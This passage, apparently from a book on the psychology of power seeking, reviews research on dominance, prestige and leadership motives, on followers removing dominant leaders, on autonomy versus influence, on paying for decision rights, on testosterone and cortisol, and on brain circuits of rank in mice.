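They did not give more, and none of the three motives alone predicted the amount donated. When the researchers considered all three together, a stronger dominance motive went with slightly smaller donations and a stronger leadership motive with slightly larger ones. In an unplanned analysis, people with a stronger prestige motive were more likely to give something, but among the 138 who gave, that motive did not predict the amount. In a separate study, people with a strong prestige motive had claimed more concern about every kind of moral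 issue on the questionnaire, so they may be less generous than their professed standards suggest.

These effects are small. The study also cannot show that anyone gave in order to be admired, because the researchers ran out of participants before they could test a comparison group that donated in private.

Results from the workplace were clearer. Suessenbach and colleagues gave the British workers and 278 American workers 11 questions about their authority, such as whether anyone reported to them. The leadership motive correlated with rank at .47 in Britain and .28 in the United States. Neither of the other motives predicted rank after the researchers controlled for the leadership motive. Men reported a stronger dominance motive than women in the British sample, but the leadership motive did not differ between the sexes in either country. Wanting to lead may help people win promotion, or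 people may come to enjoy leading after being promoted.

The direct taste for power, D in the rule for seeking a position, therefore combines different desires. The nurse who turned down the post of head of nursing may hate forcing colleagues to work nights but enjoy their respect. She might accept a post as the hospital's chief adviser on patient care, which would bring prestige and require her to give few orders.

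### How followers resist dominant people

The Moon groups lasted 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether a dominant person keeps his influence. But members of university sports teams, who know each other well, regarded both dominant and prestigious teammates as leaders. Age may also matter. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Savin-Williams in which threats and physical strength were among the best predictors of influence at ages 9 to 13 but were unrelated to it at 14 to 17.

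Few researchers have followed the same adults over time, but McClanahan, Maner and Cheng (2022) did, and they concluded that dominance and prestige both help people keep their rank as well as gain it. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Banding together to avoid exploitation*, argue that dominance may be less durable, because followers who distrust a leader can join together to remove him. They tested this in three studies with 1,246 participants in total.

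In the first study, 352 students in the Netherlands acted out a dispute at an advertising firm. In each of 58 groups, one student played the head of the firm and tried to win a secret vote on a merger. On average, groups cast about a third of a vote more against the merger, out of a possible five, for each extra point their leader scored on a seven-point dominance scale. The leader's prestige score had no reliable effect.

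However, Ronay and colleagues measured dominance with items from a questionnaire that Suessenbach and colleagues had already criticised for measuring a desire to lead. One item was about enjoying "deciding what other people should do". The students may have voted against leaders who were keen to be in charge, whether or not those leaders bullied anyone.

The second study used a cruder but clearer contrast. The researchers told 400 online workers they would join a team under a man named Anton, who would decide their bonuses. Both Anton and the team were fictitious. Half the workers read a message in which Anton boasted of being the best and threatened to throw them off the project for poor work. The other half read one in which he offered help. The workers' wish to replace him averaged 4.25 out of 7 in the first group and 2.00 in the second.

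Some of this difference may come from the design. Before the vote, the workers received a scripted reply from a supposed teammate. The reply complained about Anton when he was threatening but was friendly in the other condition. The third study avoided this problem by letting real participants talk to each other.

For that study, the researchers put 494 people into 247 pairs to play a game with a shared pot of money, which the leader would sometimes divide as he pleased. Each pair read a description of a dominant or a prestigious leader and chatted online for five minutes. Each person could then accept him, reject him, leave the group or send him a message. The leader would go only if both rejected him. If just one did, he would stay and know who had voted against him.

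A follower in this position needs to know what the other will do. Let *q* be the chance that the other person also votes to reject the leader, *G* the gain from replacing him and *L* the loss if he takes revenge. Voting against him is worthwhile if

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If *G* is 2 and *L* is 3, *q* must be above 0.6. Gossip can raise *q*, because a follower can complain about the leader and see whether the other agrees before taking any risk.

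Both followers rejected the leader in 27 of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader and in none of the 118 pairs with a prestigious leader. In 22 of those 27 pairs, the followers had explicitly agreed in the chat to reject him. Followers of the dominant leader doubted his honesty and goodwill, and their distrust was associated with more negative gossip and more joint rejections.

About four-fifths of the pairs with a dominant leader still did not jointly reject him. In 16 of those pairs, only one person voted against him. One participant decided to leave things as they were because neither member of the pair could guarantee how the other would vote. Followers also knew the leader only from a description. They might have opposed him more if he had actually cheated them, or less if he had made them money.

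The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has described similar resistance in small egalitarian societies. When someone tries to dominate the others, they may criticise or ridicule him, ignore his orders, desert him, depose him or even kill him. According to Ronay and colleagues, Boehm's 1993 analysis covered 48 small-scale societies, and he found evidence of collective action to remove an overly dominant leader in 80 percent of them. On his account, these groups are equal because followers hold down anyone who tries to rise by force, not because nobody wants to rule. He suggests that a ban on domination may have been the first moral rule any human group enforced.

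His evidence leaves room for doubt. The 80 percent figure counts societies rather than leaders, so it does not show how many bullies went unchecked. His claim about the first moral rule concerns a time long before any society that anthropologists have observed. Resistance also seems to limit domination without ending it. Cheng and colleagues note that researchers have documented dominance hierarchies even among the Tsimane, a highly egalitarian people in the Bolivian Amazon, and that many despots throughout history have exploited their subjects.

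Boehm's account may apply best where followers can easily talk to each other and act together. Ronay and colleagues suggest that dominant leaders may do better in large, divided groups, and during competition with other groups or economic uncertainty. Followers may then find it harder to organise, or may want a forceful leader on their side.

Seeking power by force therefore has drawbacks that a person might overlook when weighing up a position. Someone who rules by fear has to watch for plots, and may lose the position before it has brought much benefit. Suppose the 10 points in the nurse's sum come from five years as head of nursing, at 2 points a year. If the staff force out a bullying head after two years, the post has brought only 4 points. A head they respect may last longer, but she first has to spend years acquiring skills they admire.

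These disadvantages shrink when followers cannot remove a leader. From 1945 to 1980 Henry Ford II built up the Ford Motor Company, which his grandfather had founded, while humiliating and punishing employees at will. When they contradicted him, he reminded them that his name was on the building. They could resign, but unlike the participants in Ronay's experiments, they could not vote on who led them.

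## Power as freedom from others or as influence over them

Henry Ford II had authority over thousands of employees and took orders from almost nobody. Someone who envies his position may want his influence, his autonomy or both.

Most people expect power to bring both freedom from others and influence over them. In *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power*, 397 online workers imagined either people who had power or people who lacked it, and rated them on seven-point scales. On average, they rated powerful people 5.9 for influence and 5.8 for autonomy, and powerless people 2.2 for influence and 2.8 for autonomy. A person who wants only one of these things may therefore say that she wants power.

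### What makes people stop wanting power

What satisfies a desire can show what the person wanted. If a glass of water ends a craving for tea, the person was probably just thirsty. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) describes nine studies, across Europe, the United States and India, of what satisfies the desire for power.

Some questionnaire statements measured autonomy, such as being able to follow one's own wishes, and others measured influence, such as being in control of other people. In two of the experiments, 205 Americans and 181 Indians recalled a time when they had, or lacked, either control over others or freedom from others' control.

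The extent to which people experienced power as autonomy, but not as influence, predicted how much they desired it. People who gained autonomy then wanted power less, while those who gained influence wanted it as much as before. Lammers and colleagues concluded that people want power to control their own fate, not to be masters over others.

According to *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017), van Dijke and Poppe found in 2006 that people who could increase either their autonomy or their influence were more likely to increase their autonomy.

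Inesi, Botti and colleagues suspected that power over others and choice over one's own life both satisfy a need for personal control. If so, people who lack one should want more of the other. Medical Xpress' *It's all about control* (2011) describes an experiment in which participants read about a boss or an employee and imagined how they would feel in that role. Leach and colleagues cite this research as evidence that more autonomy can satisfy a general need for power, and that more influence can relieve the powerlessness people feel when they lack autonomy.

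The second of these results seems to conflict with Lammers and colleagues' finding that influence does not satisfy the desire for power. But a boss usually has both more freedom and more influence than an employee, so people who imagine being a boss may be enjoying the freedom.

There are two reasons to doubt the claim that people don't want power over others. People may hide this desire, since wanting freedom sounds better than wanting to control colleagues. Some desires also grow when people satisfy them, as when eating one salted peanut makes someone want another. If influence works the same way, people could enjoy it a great deal and still want just as much power after getting some.

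### Whether influence brings autonomy

If people seek influence to gain autonomy, it matters whether influence brings autonomy. Leach and colleagues combined new data from 298 students with data from 498 people in earlier studies, including the Americans and Indians above. Participants recalled a time when they had or lacked control over others, or when they were free from or subject to others' control. As a neutral comparison, some instead recalled their last grocery trip. All participants then rated how much control they had had over what happened to them and to other people.

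The table shows how much autonomy people felt when they had control over others, compared with each of the other situations. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how far people's ratings typically fall from the average.

| Having control over others, compared with | Difference in felt autonomy |
|---|---|
| Having no control over others | 0.15 (not reliable) |
| Buying groceries | −0.09 (not reliable) |
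| Being free from others' control | −0.70 |
| Being under others' control | 1.41 |

People who recalled controlling others felt much freer than people who recalled being controlled, but no freer than people who recalled shopping. Influence may therefore help people escape someone else's control without adding much freedom beyond that. In a second study, of 266 students, the link between influence and autonomy was clearest among those with little power, although it also appeared at one fairly high level of power.

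The first result in the table is uncertain. The plausible range runs from −0.47 to 0.77, so influence might increase autonomy considerably or reduce it somewhat. Results also varied between samples. A student who remembers having control over others may be thinking of babysitting for an evening, and such memories are weak evidence about the effects of running a company.

Leach and colleagues offer an explanation that does apply to companies. Modern managers have to look after their subordinates' interests, and their own superiors evaluate them closely, so each promotion brings new duties as well as authority. The last study by Lammers and colleagues gives some evidence that this changes at the very top of an organisation, where nobody inside it can overrule the person in charge.

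If this is right, many people who seek promotion to gain freedom are mistaken. Leach and colleagues suggest that power looks more liberating than it is because tyrants and rich bankers come to mind more easily than power-holders weighed down by responsibility.

### Paying to decide for someone else

Economists have tried to find out whether people want power by looking at what they will give up for it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that people value the right to make a decision beyond the money it brings them. This helps explain why, in related experiments, people often refused to hand a decision to a partner even when both would have earned more if they had.

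These decisions affected both players' earnings. Someone who kept the right to decide might have enjoyed controlling the partner's pay or disliked letting the partner control hers. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they could not distinguish between these reasons in their experiment.

Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, designed a game to separate the desire for influence over others from the desire for autonomy or respect. Two anonymous players each start with $12.30. One of them can pay a price, which varies from round to round, to set the other's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Paying gives her no autonomy, because her own earnings are certain either way, and no respect, because the other player never learns what she did.

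She might still pay because she cares how much the other player gets. The second part of the game tests for this. Suppose she paid $1 and gave the other player $16.30. She now chooses between that same result ($11.30 for her, $16.30 for the other) and the one she rejected ($12.30 each). If she wanted the other player to have more money, she should make the same choice again. If she takes the $12.30, she must have paid the dollar for something else, and the main thing missing from the second part is the chance to set the amount herself. The highest prices she accepts in the two parts give an estimate of her taste for power:

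taste for power = highest price for choosing − highest price for the same result without choosing

Someone who would pay up to $1.50 to choose a result, but only up to 50 cents to get the same result without choosing, values the choosing at about a dollar. This amount is D in the rule for seeking a position.

Pikulina and Tergiman ran the game with 288 American undergraduates. They based their main results on the 178 who answered consistently, meaning that a student who refused one price also refused all higher ones.

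| What the student was willing to pay for | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Neither choosing nor the result | 47.8% |
| Choosing, but not the result | 27.5% |
| Both, but more for choosing | 4.5% |
| Both equally | 11.2% |
| Less for choosing, or refused to choose even for a small payment | 4.0% |
| Could not be classified | 5.1% |

The second and third rows add up to the 32 percent who liked power. Including the students with inconsistent answers made little difference, since 25.3 percent of the whole group paid for choosing alone.

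The students who paid only to choose seemed to care little about what they chose. They gave the other player $9.91 on average, less than the $12.30 that player would have received if the students had kept their money. Students who cared about the result gave an average of $16.04, close to the maximum.

These students wanted to decide another person's earnings themselves. This taste almost disappeared when a charity replaced the other player, although the choices were the same, which suggests that the students did not simply like making choices. It also almost disappeared when paying meant that a computer would pick the other player's earnings at random, so changing those earnings without choosing them was not enough.

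In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let players choose how much power to buy, up to $2. If each dollar let a player add up to $4 to a stranger's earnings, a player who spent $1 and added only $1 would have wasted 75 cents, because 25 cents would have been enough. Players often bought more power than they used, and many spent as much to control worthless points as to control money. It made no difference whether the other person would find out who had held the power. Gidseg concludes that players liked having options over someone else's outcome.

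Players might also pay for control over worthless points because they are bored, since a player who never buys anything has little to do. Pikulina and Tergiman guarded against this by making everyone type something after each decision. Some of Gidseg's players showed little interest in power, with 24 percent buying it no more than once.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, took the question beyond American universities, to 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first chose repeatedly between two ways of dividing points between two strangers. One division always gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the second stranger an amount that changed until the participant had no preference.

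Participants then said how much they would pay to choose between those two divisions for a new pair of strangers, instead of letting another participant choose. Since they liked both divisions equally, they had no reason to care which one the other participant would pick. B is therefore zero in the rule for seeking a position, and only the taste for power can justify paying. Of the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41.4 percent paid to keep the decision, 39.8 percent would pay nothing either way, and 18.8 percent paid to avoid it.

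The measure is imperfect because people who still slightly preferred one division would have had a small reason to pay to make the decision. But this cannot explain why nearly a fifth paid to avoid making it. Pikulina and Tergiman found far fewer people with such an aversion, perhaps because they tested for it mainly by offering students 25 cents to choose.

The opposite preferences partly cancel out. Those who paid to keep the decision gave up 8.2 percent of their money on average, and those who paid to avoid it gave up 4.7 percent. The average across everyone is therefore

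0.414 × 8.2 − 0.188 × 4.7 ≈ 2.5 percent

This average hides a division among people, so on its own it could give the impression that they hardly care about influence. Lammers and colleagues' finding may hide a similar division. Influence may attract a substantial minority and repel a smaller one, even if it does not drive the desire for power in most people.

Some experiments have found no taste for power. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated three reasons for wanting to keep a decision: independence from others, power over them and self-reliance. In both France and Japan, only self-reliance had a reliable effect. Pikulina and Tergiman note that in an earlier version of this work, players could only change the chances of what someone else would receive. Their own students would not pay for that kind of power either.

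People also value autonomy when it brings them no practical benefit. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that this wish to choose for oneself is widespread in nine countries, though much stronger in some than in others.

The experiments on power show that some people will pay for influence over others even when it has no practical use. The sums were small, about a dollar in Pikulina and Tergiman's game, and the power lasted only a moment and brought no burdens such as handling complaints or taking calls in the evening. Gomez-Martinez and Herz note that their method cannot show whether this desire is stronger or weaker than the practical reasons for wanting power.

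### Three hard cases

If the nurse wanted power only for autonomy, she was right to refuse a post that would have taken away her free evenings, and an offer to supervise even more people would not have changed her mind.

Suppose a colleague takes the job, knowing about the phone calls, and a year later would still make the same choice. The autonomy account can explain this only if the job gives her some other kind of freedom, such as a salary that lets her retire early. Otherwise she must enjoy being in charge or want what the job lets her do for patients. If she instead regrets taking it, she may have expected influence to bring freedom and found that it didn't.

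A plumber who works alone already has the freedom that many employees hope to gain through promotion. She may seem uninterested in power if she turns away enough jobs to employ three people, but hiring staff would mean paying their wages every month and answering for their mistakes. The autonomy account explains her choice easily, but so does a dislike of giving orders. Offering her a partner who would handle all the hiring and paperwork could separate the two explanations. If she still wanted no staff, losing freedom was probably not her reason for refusing.

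The autonomy account explains less well why a retired civil servant would campaign to chair her residents' association. Her pension is secure and nobody tells her how to spend the day. As chair, she would have to sit through meetings and listen to complaints about the bins. She may want lower service charges or her neighbours' respect, or she may simply like running things, but she can hardly be seeking freedom.

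### How much autonomy is enough

Schüler, Baumann and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs*, compare two theories of these desires. In McClelland's theory, people learn to want power, some much more than others. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, autonomy is a need that everyone has to satisfy to some degree. Schüler and colleagues describe a way of combining the theories, in which people differ in what they want but all need a certain amount of things like autonomy.

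The desire for autonomy can be satisfied with a modest amount of power. A plumber who sets her own hours and chooses her own jobs has no one left to break free from. The desire for influence has no such limit, because there is always someone else to influence. A person who mainly wants autonomy may therefore stop seeking power long before she reaches a high position.

She can stop only if her freedom is secure. If one builder provides most of the plumber's work, he can dictate her hours by threatening to go elsewhere. She then needs other customers or savings, even though she wants no more freedom than before. Someone already under another person's control may find such protection hard to get. In Leach and colleagues' research, people who recalled being controlled by others also felt they had 0.60 standard deviations less influence than people who recalled buying groceries.

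The plumber can solve her problem by finding a few more customers, but the problem is harder to solve when one person's protection threatens someone else. Suppose two rival shopkeepers want only to stay in business, but either could ruin the other in a price war. Each feels safe only with 10 percent more savings than the other. If the first has £100,000, the second needs £110,000, so the first needs £121,000. After ten steps, one of them needs about £259,000, although neither wants to control the other. Hobbes's kings were in much the same position. The shopkeepers could both stop at £100,000 if they trusted each other.

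## Hormones and brain systems behind dominance

Some people will pay to control strangers' earnings, as Gomez-Martinez and Herz found, and others will pay to avoid it. In humans, testosterone has turned out to be only weakly linked to such differences, and the largest experiment found no effect. Many people would expect a stronger link, and biologists had good reasons to look for one.

### Where testosterone comes from

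Testosterone production starts in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. The hypothalamus releases a hormone that makes the pituitary gland, just below it, send luteinising hormone into the blood. Luteinising hormone then makes the testes produce testosterone. The ovaries also produce it, in much smaller amounts, and the adrenal glands above the kidneys add a little in both sexes. When testosterone in the blood rises, the hypothalamus and pituitary reduce their signals and production slows. Levels are highest in the morning, so researchers comparing people's levels have to account for the time of day each sample was taken.

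In 1990 the biologist John Wingfield and his colleagues proposed the *challenge hypothesis* to explain a pattern in birds. A male's testosterone rises when rivals challenge him for territory or mates and falls when he is feeding his young. High testosterone helps him fight but makes him a worse father, so he does best if it rises only when he has to compete. The psychologist John Archer argued in 2006 that much of this also applies to people, who compete for jobs and reputations as well as mates. If so, people with more testosterone might seek rank more eagerly.

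Researchers can test whether testosterone is linked to dominance by measuring people's baseline testosterone, usually in saliva, while they are at rest. But a correlation between the two does not show which causes the other, because gaining rank may raise testosterone. Measuring testosterone before and after a contest shows how winning or losing affects it. To find out whether testosterone changes behaviour, researchers have to give it to some people and a placebo to others.

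### Baseline levels

Archer's 2006 meta-analysis found that baseline testosterone correlated with dominance at .12 in men and .28 in women. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in dominance associated with differences in testosterone, which is about 1.4 percent among men and 7.8 percent among women. Knowing a man's testosterone level would therefore hardly help in guessing how dominant he was.

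Later results were no stronger. In *Testosterone, Cortisol, and Status-Striving Personality Features* (2019), Grebe, Del Giudice and colleagues combined seven samples from their own laboratories, totaling 718 people. They had collected the data to study other questions, so they had no reason to publish only the samples that showed a link. Participants answered questions about, for example, whether they were forceful, stood up to rivals or had humiliated someone of their own sex in the past two days. The average correlation between testosterone and such measures was .07 in men and .09 in women, too small to rule out chance. The researchers also cite a 2016 meta-analysis in which van der Meij and colleagues found no relationship between testosterone and leadership.

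People may describe their own behaviour inaccurately, which could hide a stronger link. Grebe and colleagues relied on self-reports, apart from romantic partners' ratings in one sample. Researchers have also compared testosterone with the stories people write about pictures, a measure that avoids this problem.

### Who gains testosterone from winning

Testosterone tends to rise more in winners than in losers, according to a 2017 meta-analysis that Grebe and colleagues cite. Geniole and Carre (2018) review evidence that such rapid changes adjust later behaviour, including risk taking, competitiveness and aggression. This adjustment would be useful if recent winners are likely to win again and recent losers would do better to withdraw.

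But some people care more about winning than others. In a 2002 study of 66 men, Schultheiss and Rohde tested whether the power motive predicts who gains testosterone. They measured each man's power motive from stories he wrote about pictures, then had the men compete in pairs in a contest with a fixed outcome. A stronger power motive was associated with larger testosterone gains among winners and with falling testosterone among losers. The pattern was clearest in men with low activity inhibition, who do little to restrain their impulses.

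The 2005 contest experiment, in which people with high power scores were better at learning behaviour that helped them win, produced similar hormone results in men. But women with high power scores tended to gain testosterone after the contest, especially if they lost. Stanton and Schultheiss measured estradiol, the main female sex hormone, in a 2007 study of 49 women. Among women with high power scores, estradiol rose in winners and fell in losers, which matched the pattern for testosterone in men. Women with higher power scores also had more estradiol before the contest.

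These studies suggest that winning has a bodily effect mainly on people who find influence rewarding. Someone with a weak power motive could win repeatedly with little of this response, and so have less reason to compete again. But the samples were small, especially after the researchers divided them into winners and losers, and the story test gives rather different scores from one session to the next. Because the women's results fitted the theory for estradiol but not for testosterone, the theory needs a test in which researchers name the hormone in advance.

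### Does cortisol block testosterone?

In 2010 the psychologists Pranjal Mehta and Robert Josephs proposed the *dual-hormone hypothesis* to explain why testosterone and dominance might be so weakly linked. It holds that testosterone goes with dominance only in people with low *cortisol*, because high cortisol blocks testosterone's effect. The adrenal glands release cortisol during stress and physical effort. It can make the pituitary less sensitive to signals from the hypothalamus, and it may also act directly on the testes and ovaries.

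Two studies found that testosterone predicted dominance best when cortisol was low. In the first, observers rated men and women who were directing a partner through a puzzle. In the second, men who had just finished a contest decided whether to challenge their opponent again, and the result also depended on whether the man had won.

Statisticians call this an interaction, and they test for it by adding the product of the two hormones to an equation:

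dominance = a × T + b × C + c × (T × C)

*T* and *C* are a person's testosterone and cortisol, in standard deviations above or below average. The effect of raising testosterone by one standard deviation is *a* + *c* × *C*. The hypothesis is that this effect falls as cortisol rises, so *c* must be negative.

*A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis* (Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues, 2019) combined 33 studies with 8,538 participants. The average interaction between testosterone and cortisol was in the predicted direction but tiny, at −.061. As a rough illustration, suppose the effect of testosterone is .12 at average cortisol, which is Archer's figure for men, and the interaction is −.06. The effect would then be .18 in men with cortisol one standard deviation below average and .06 in men with cortisol one standard deviation above. It would disappear completely only when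 cortisol was two standard deviations above average, a level reached by about one person in forty.

Even this small figure may be too high. Dekkers and colleagues found signs that journals had published favourable results more readily, and that researchers had chosen analyses that made their results look stronger.

Grebe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining how far published results cleared the usual threshold for statistical significance. They estimated that a typical study had only a 16 percent chance of detecting the interaction if it was real. At that rate, about nine of the 55 published results they had collected should have been significant, but 21 were. Selective publication could explain the excess, but the 16 percent estimate is uncertain. The chance of detection could plausibly have been as high as 44 percent, in which case about 24 results should have been significant.

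In Grebe and colleagues' own seven samples, the average interaction was .02 in both sexes, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. None of the individual traits showed a reliable interaction either. Most of the samples were too small to provide more than weak evidence against the hypothesis on their own, so the average is more informative.

The hypothesis has also been hard to test because researchers disagree about what would count as support. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. One study linked high baseline testosterone and falling cortisol to rejecting unfair offers, while another linked rising testosterone and falling cortisol to accepting them. Grebe and colleagues observe that it is unclear which combination of hormones and behaviour is the right test.

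In 2020, Erik Knight, Mehta and two colleagues defended the hypothesis, arguing that the results vary because the interaction depends on the situation, such as whether people see cues to someone's status or feel that their own status is threatened. This is plausible for a hormone that responds to challenges. In 2022, Knight and others reported an experiment in which testosterone's effect on men's competitiveness depended on both cortisol and cues to an opponent's status. But unless researchers specify beforehand which situations should produce the effect, they can attribute any failure to find it to the situation, and no result can count against the hypothesis.

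### Giving people testosterone

Burnham (2007), in *High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers*, found that men who refused $5 out of $40 had higher testosterone than men who accepted it, perhaps because they saw a low offer as a challenge. The first experiments with doses of testosterone seemed promising. Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009), in *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, gave 25 men testosterone on one occasion and a placebo on another. The men were 27 percent less generous after the testosterone.

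By contrast, Eisenegger and colleagues found that women who received testosterone made higher offers. These findings could both be true if testosterone makes people seek status by whatever means works, threatening others in some situations and impressing them with generosity in others. A 2016 experiment by Dreher and colleagues fits this idea, since men who received testosterone punished stingy proposers more harshly and rewarded generous ones more. Nave, Nadler and colleagues reported in *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (2018) that a dose also affected what men wanted to buy.

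*The role of exogenous testosterone and social environment* (Polo, Fajardo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether testosterone promotes status seeking in general. Each of 95 young Chilean men received testosterone in one session and a placebo in another. If the idea were right, testosterone should have made them more aggressive where dominance could bring status and more cooperative where prestige could. It affected neither aggression nor cooperation.

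Two other experiments, which researchers in Europe and the United States designed independently, also found no effect of testosterone distinguishable from zero on men's willingness to compete, confidence or risk taking. *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete* (Nadler, Wibral and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 91 men in one experiment and 242 in the other, who made economic decisions either about four hours or about a day after the dose.

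The most thorough test is a preregistered trial with 1,000 Canadian men, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025). Half the men received a nasal gel containing testosterone and the other half a placebo, and neither the men nor the staff knew who had received which. The men began their tasks half an hour after the dose. In earlier research, the same dose raised testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80 percent within that time.

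In one task, they chose between a fixed payment for each problem they solved and a tournament that paid according to how they did against someone else. They also played the ultimatum game, and divided $10 with a person who had no say. The differences between the groups were close to zero:

| Behaviour | Prediction for testosterone | Actual difference | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the tournament | more often | +1.9 percentage points | −4.1 to +7.9 |
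| Offer in the ultimatum game | higher | +$0.06 | −$0.09 to +$0.19 |
| Unfair offers rejected | more | +1.5 percentage points | −2.6 to +5.6 |
| Gift to a person with no say | smaller | −$0.04 | −$0.30 to +$0.22 |

Testosterone did not affect trust, risk taking or donations to charity either. The dose did not make men who described themselves as dominant any more likely than other men to choose the tournament. Baseline cortisol did not change testosterone's effect in the way the dual-hormone hypothesis predicts. Two of the hypothesis's defenders, Knight and Mehta, were among the researchers who tested it. They could still reply that the trial did not vary what men knew about their opponents' status.

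The trial had 10 to 20 times as many participants as most earlier experiments. The studies that reported effects on such tasks included between 24 and 118 participants. Small studies produce erratic results, and researchers who measure many hormones and behaviours can usually find some combination that looks significant. Dreber and colleagues think these problems may explain why so many earlier findings failed to hold up.

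A single-dose trial cannot show what testosterone does over years, or how it shapes the brain before birth and during puberty. In the one long experiment cited, 200 menopausal women took testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks, and their economic decisions did not differ between the groups. The men's trial also provides no evidence about younger women. Earlier studies with the same nasal dose reported effects on men's aggression, so the hormone may influence how men react to provocation without changing how they handle money.

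A more basic limitation is that none of the tasks offered anyone a position of power. A man may avoid tournaments because he is bad at arithmetic and still enjoy giving orders. Pikulina and Tergiman's game, in which players pay to set a stranger's earnings, would test the desire for power more directly.

In *How testosterone administration affects social rank perceptions*, Ye, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that testosterone did not change how dominant or prestigious men thought actors in photographs were. They gave 110 Chinese men testosterone or a placebo before showing them the photographs. Some actors stood in a dominant pose, with a wide stance, lowered head and no smile. Others tilted their heads up and smiled slightly, which people associate with prestige. The men recognised both poses.

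Ye and colleagues did find a subtler difference. Men given a placebo rated smiling, prestigious-looking actors as more prestigious partly because they liked them. This link was less than half as strong in men given testosterone. However, a statistical model that included such effects of testosterone predicted the ratings no better than one that left them out. The researchers also measured liking with one question and did not check the men's hormone levels.

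### Testosterone and seniority in a rugby team

Laboratory games between strangers may miss effects that depend on a real hierarchy. At one Japanese university, a rugby player's place in the team depends strictly on his year of study. Inoue, Takahashi and colleagues (2017), in *Testosterone promotes either dominance or submissiveness in the Ultimatum Game*, had the players divide money with their teammates. The researchers measured how far each player gave way:

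acquiescence = amount he offers − smallest amount he will accept

Each player's score is the amount he offers out of 1,000 yen minus the smallest offer he would accept, so a higher score means he yields more. A player who offers 400 yen and would accept 300 scores 100, while one who offers 300 but insists on 400 scores −100. Higher testosterone was associated with yielding less among the most senior players and yielding more among junior players.

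Two years later, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues tested 71 members of the team, including 30 who had taken part before (*Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players’ status increases*, 2023). In the combined data, players with high testosterone tended to give way in the first study and to be more demanding in the second. The returning players' testosterone had not risen reliably as they gained seniority, but its relationship to their behaviour had changed. Cortisol did not alter the pattern.

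This fits the idea that testosterone promotes whatever behaviour serves a person's rank. On a team where players rise by staying, a first-year student gains nothing by defying his seniors. But the new study did not replicate the finding that junior players with high testosterone acquiesce more. The pattern over time appeared only for acquiescence, not for the players' offers or minimum demands taken separately. Every returning player had become more senior, so the researchers could not compare them with players who had stayed at the same rank. They caution against overestimating the influence of hormones, since players were more demanding towards juniors regardless of hormone levels.

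### Changing a mouse's rank

Neuroscientists can change activity in a mouse's brain and see whether its rank changes. To measure rank, they place two mice at opposite ends of a tube too narrow for them to pass each other. The mouse that makes the other back out wins. Testing every pair among four cage mates takes six contests, and the results usually form a clear and fairly stable ranking.

In 2011 a team that included the neuroscientist Hailan Hu compared brain cells from mice of different ranks. The cells came from the *medial prefrontal cortex*, a region near the front of the brain where its two halves meet. Excitatory connections, which make cells more likely to fire, were stronger there in higher-ranking mice. Strengthening these connections raised a mouse's rank, and weakening them lowered it.

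In a 2017 follow-up, Hu and other colleagues recorded from cells in the upper part of the region during contests and found that some fired when a mouse pushed its opponent or resisted being pushed. They then altered some cells so that light would activate them. As soon as the light came on, mice began to beat opponents that usually outranked them. Suppressing activity in the region made mice lose.

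Mice that had won enough contests this way tended to keep their higher rank after the stimulation ended, while those with only a few wins fell back. The lasting change depended on connections from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The change also carried over to a different contest, in which mice competed for a warm corner of a cold cage. Winning can therefore change a mouse's brain so that it is more likely to win again.

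### How people's brains track rank

For ethical reasons, researchers cannot repeat these experiments on people, but they can use brain scanners to see which regions become more active as people learn about rank. In *Know your place* (Zink and colleagues, 2008), participants played a game alongside supposed players ranked above or below them. Seeing a higher-ranked player increased activity in regions that deal with attention and value, even though the participants were not competing against that player. When ranks could change, seeing a superior also increased activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

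In a 2016 study by Kumaran and colleagues, participants learned who had more power in their own group and in someone else's. The medial prefrontal cortex responded selectively when they updated their knowledge of their own group. The amygdala and the hippocampus, which is important for memory, tracked people's ranks in both groups.

Another 2016 experiment came closer to the contests between mice. Ligneul and colleagues scanned people as they played a competitive game against three opponents of different skill. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked what the players were learning about each opponent's strength. The researchers then passed a weak electric current through the scalps of other players to make this area more excitable. These players gave more weight to their victories relative to their defeats when they judged their own standing.

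A person who gives more weight to victories may become overconfident, but this does not mean that the current made anyone want power or gain it. The medial prefrontal cortex is also active when people think about themselves or about other people's thoughts, so activity there is not necessarily a sign of a desire for rank. It is also uncertain whether the region Hu's team stimulated in mice matches the region with the same name in people, whose prefrontal cortex is much larger and structured differently.

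The tube contest also resembles only one way of gaining rank. A mouse wins by pushing, which is a form of dominance, but people can gain prestige by teaching others or lead because a group asked them to. The nurse who turned down the job of head of nursing was not backing away from a stronger rival. A mouse that backs out of the tube may care little about rank or may give up easily, and researchers cannot tell which from the contest.

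## Whether manipulation and selfishness win power

Researchers who followed students for about 14 years found that the selfish and aggressive ones had gained no more power at work than the others. Many people nonetheless assume that the powerful rose by lying, flattering and setting rivals against each other, and manipulative people do often win bargaining games in the laboratory.

### Measuring Machiavellianism

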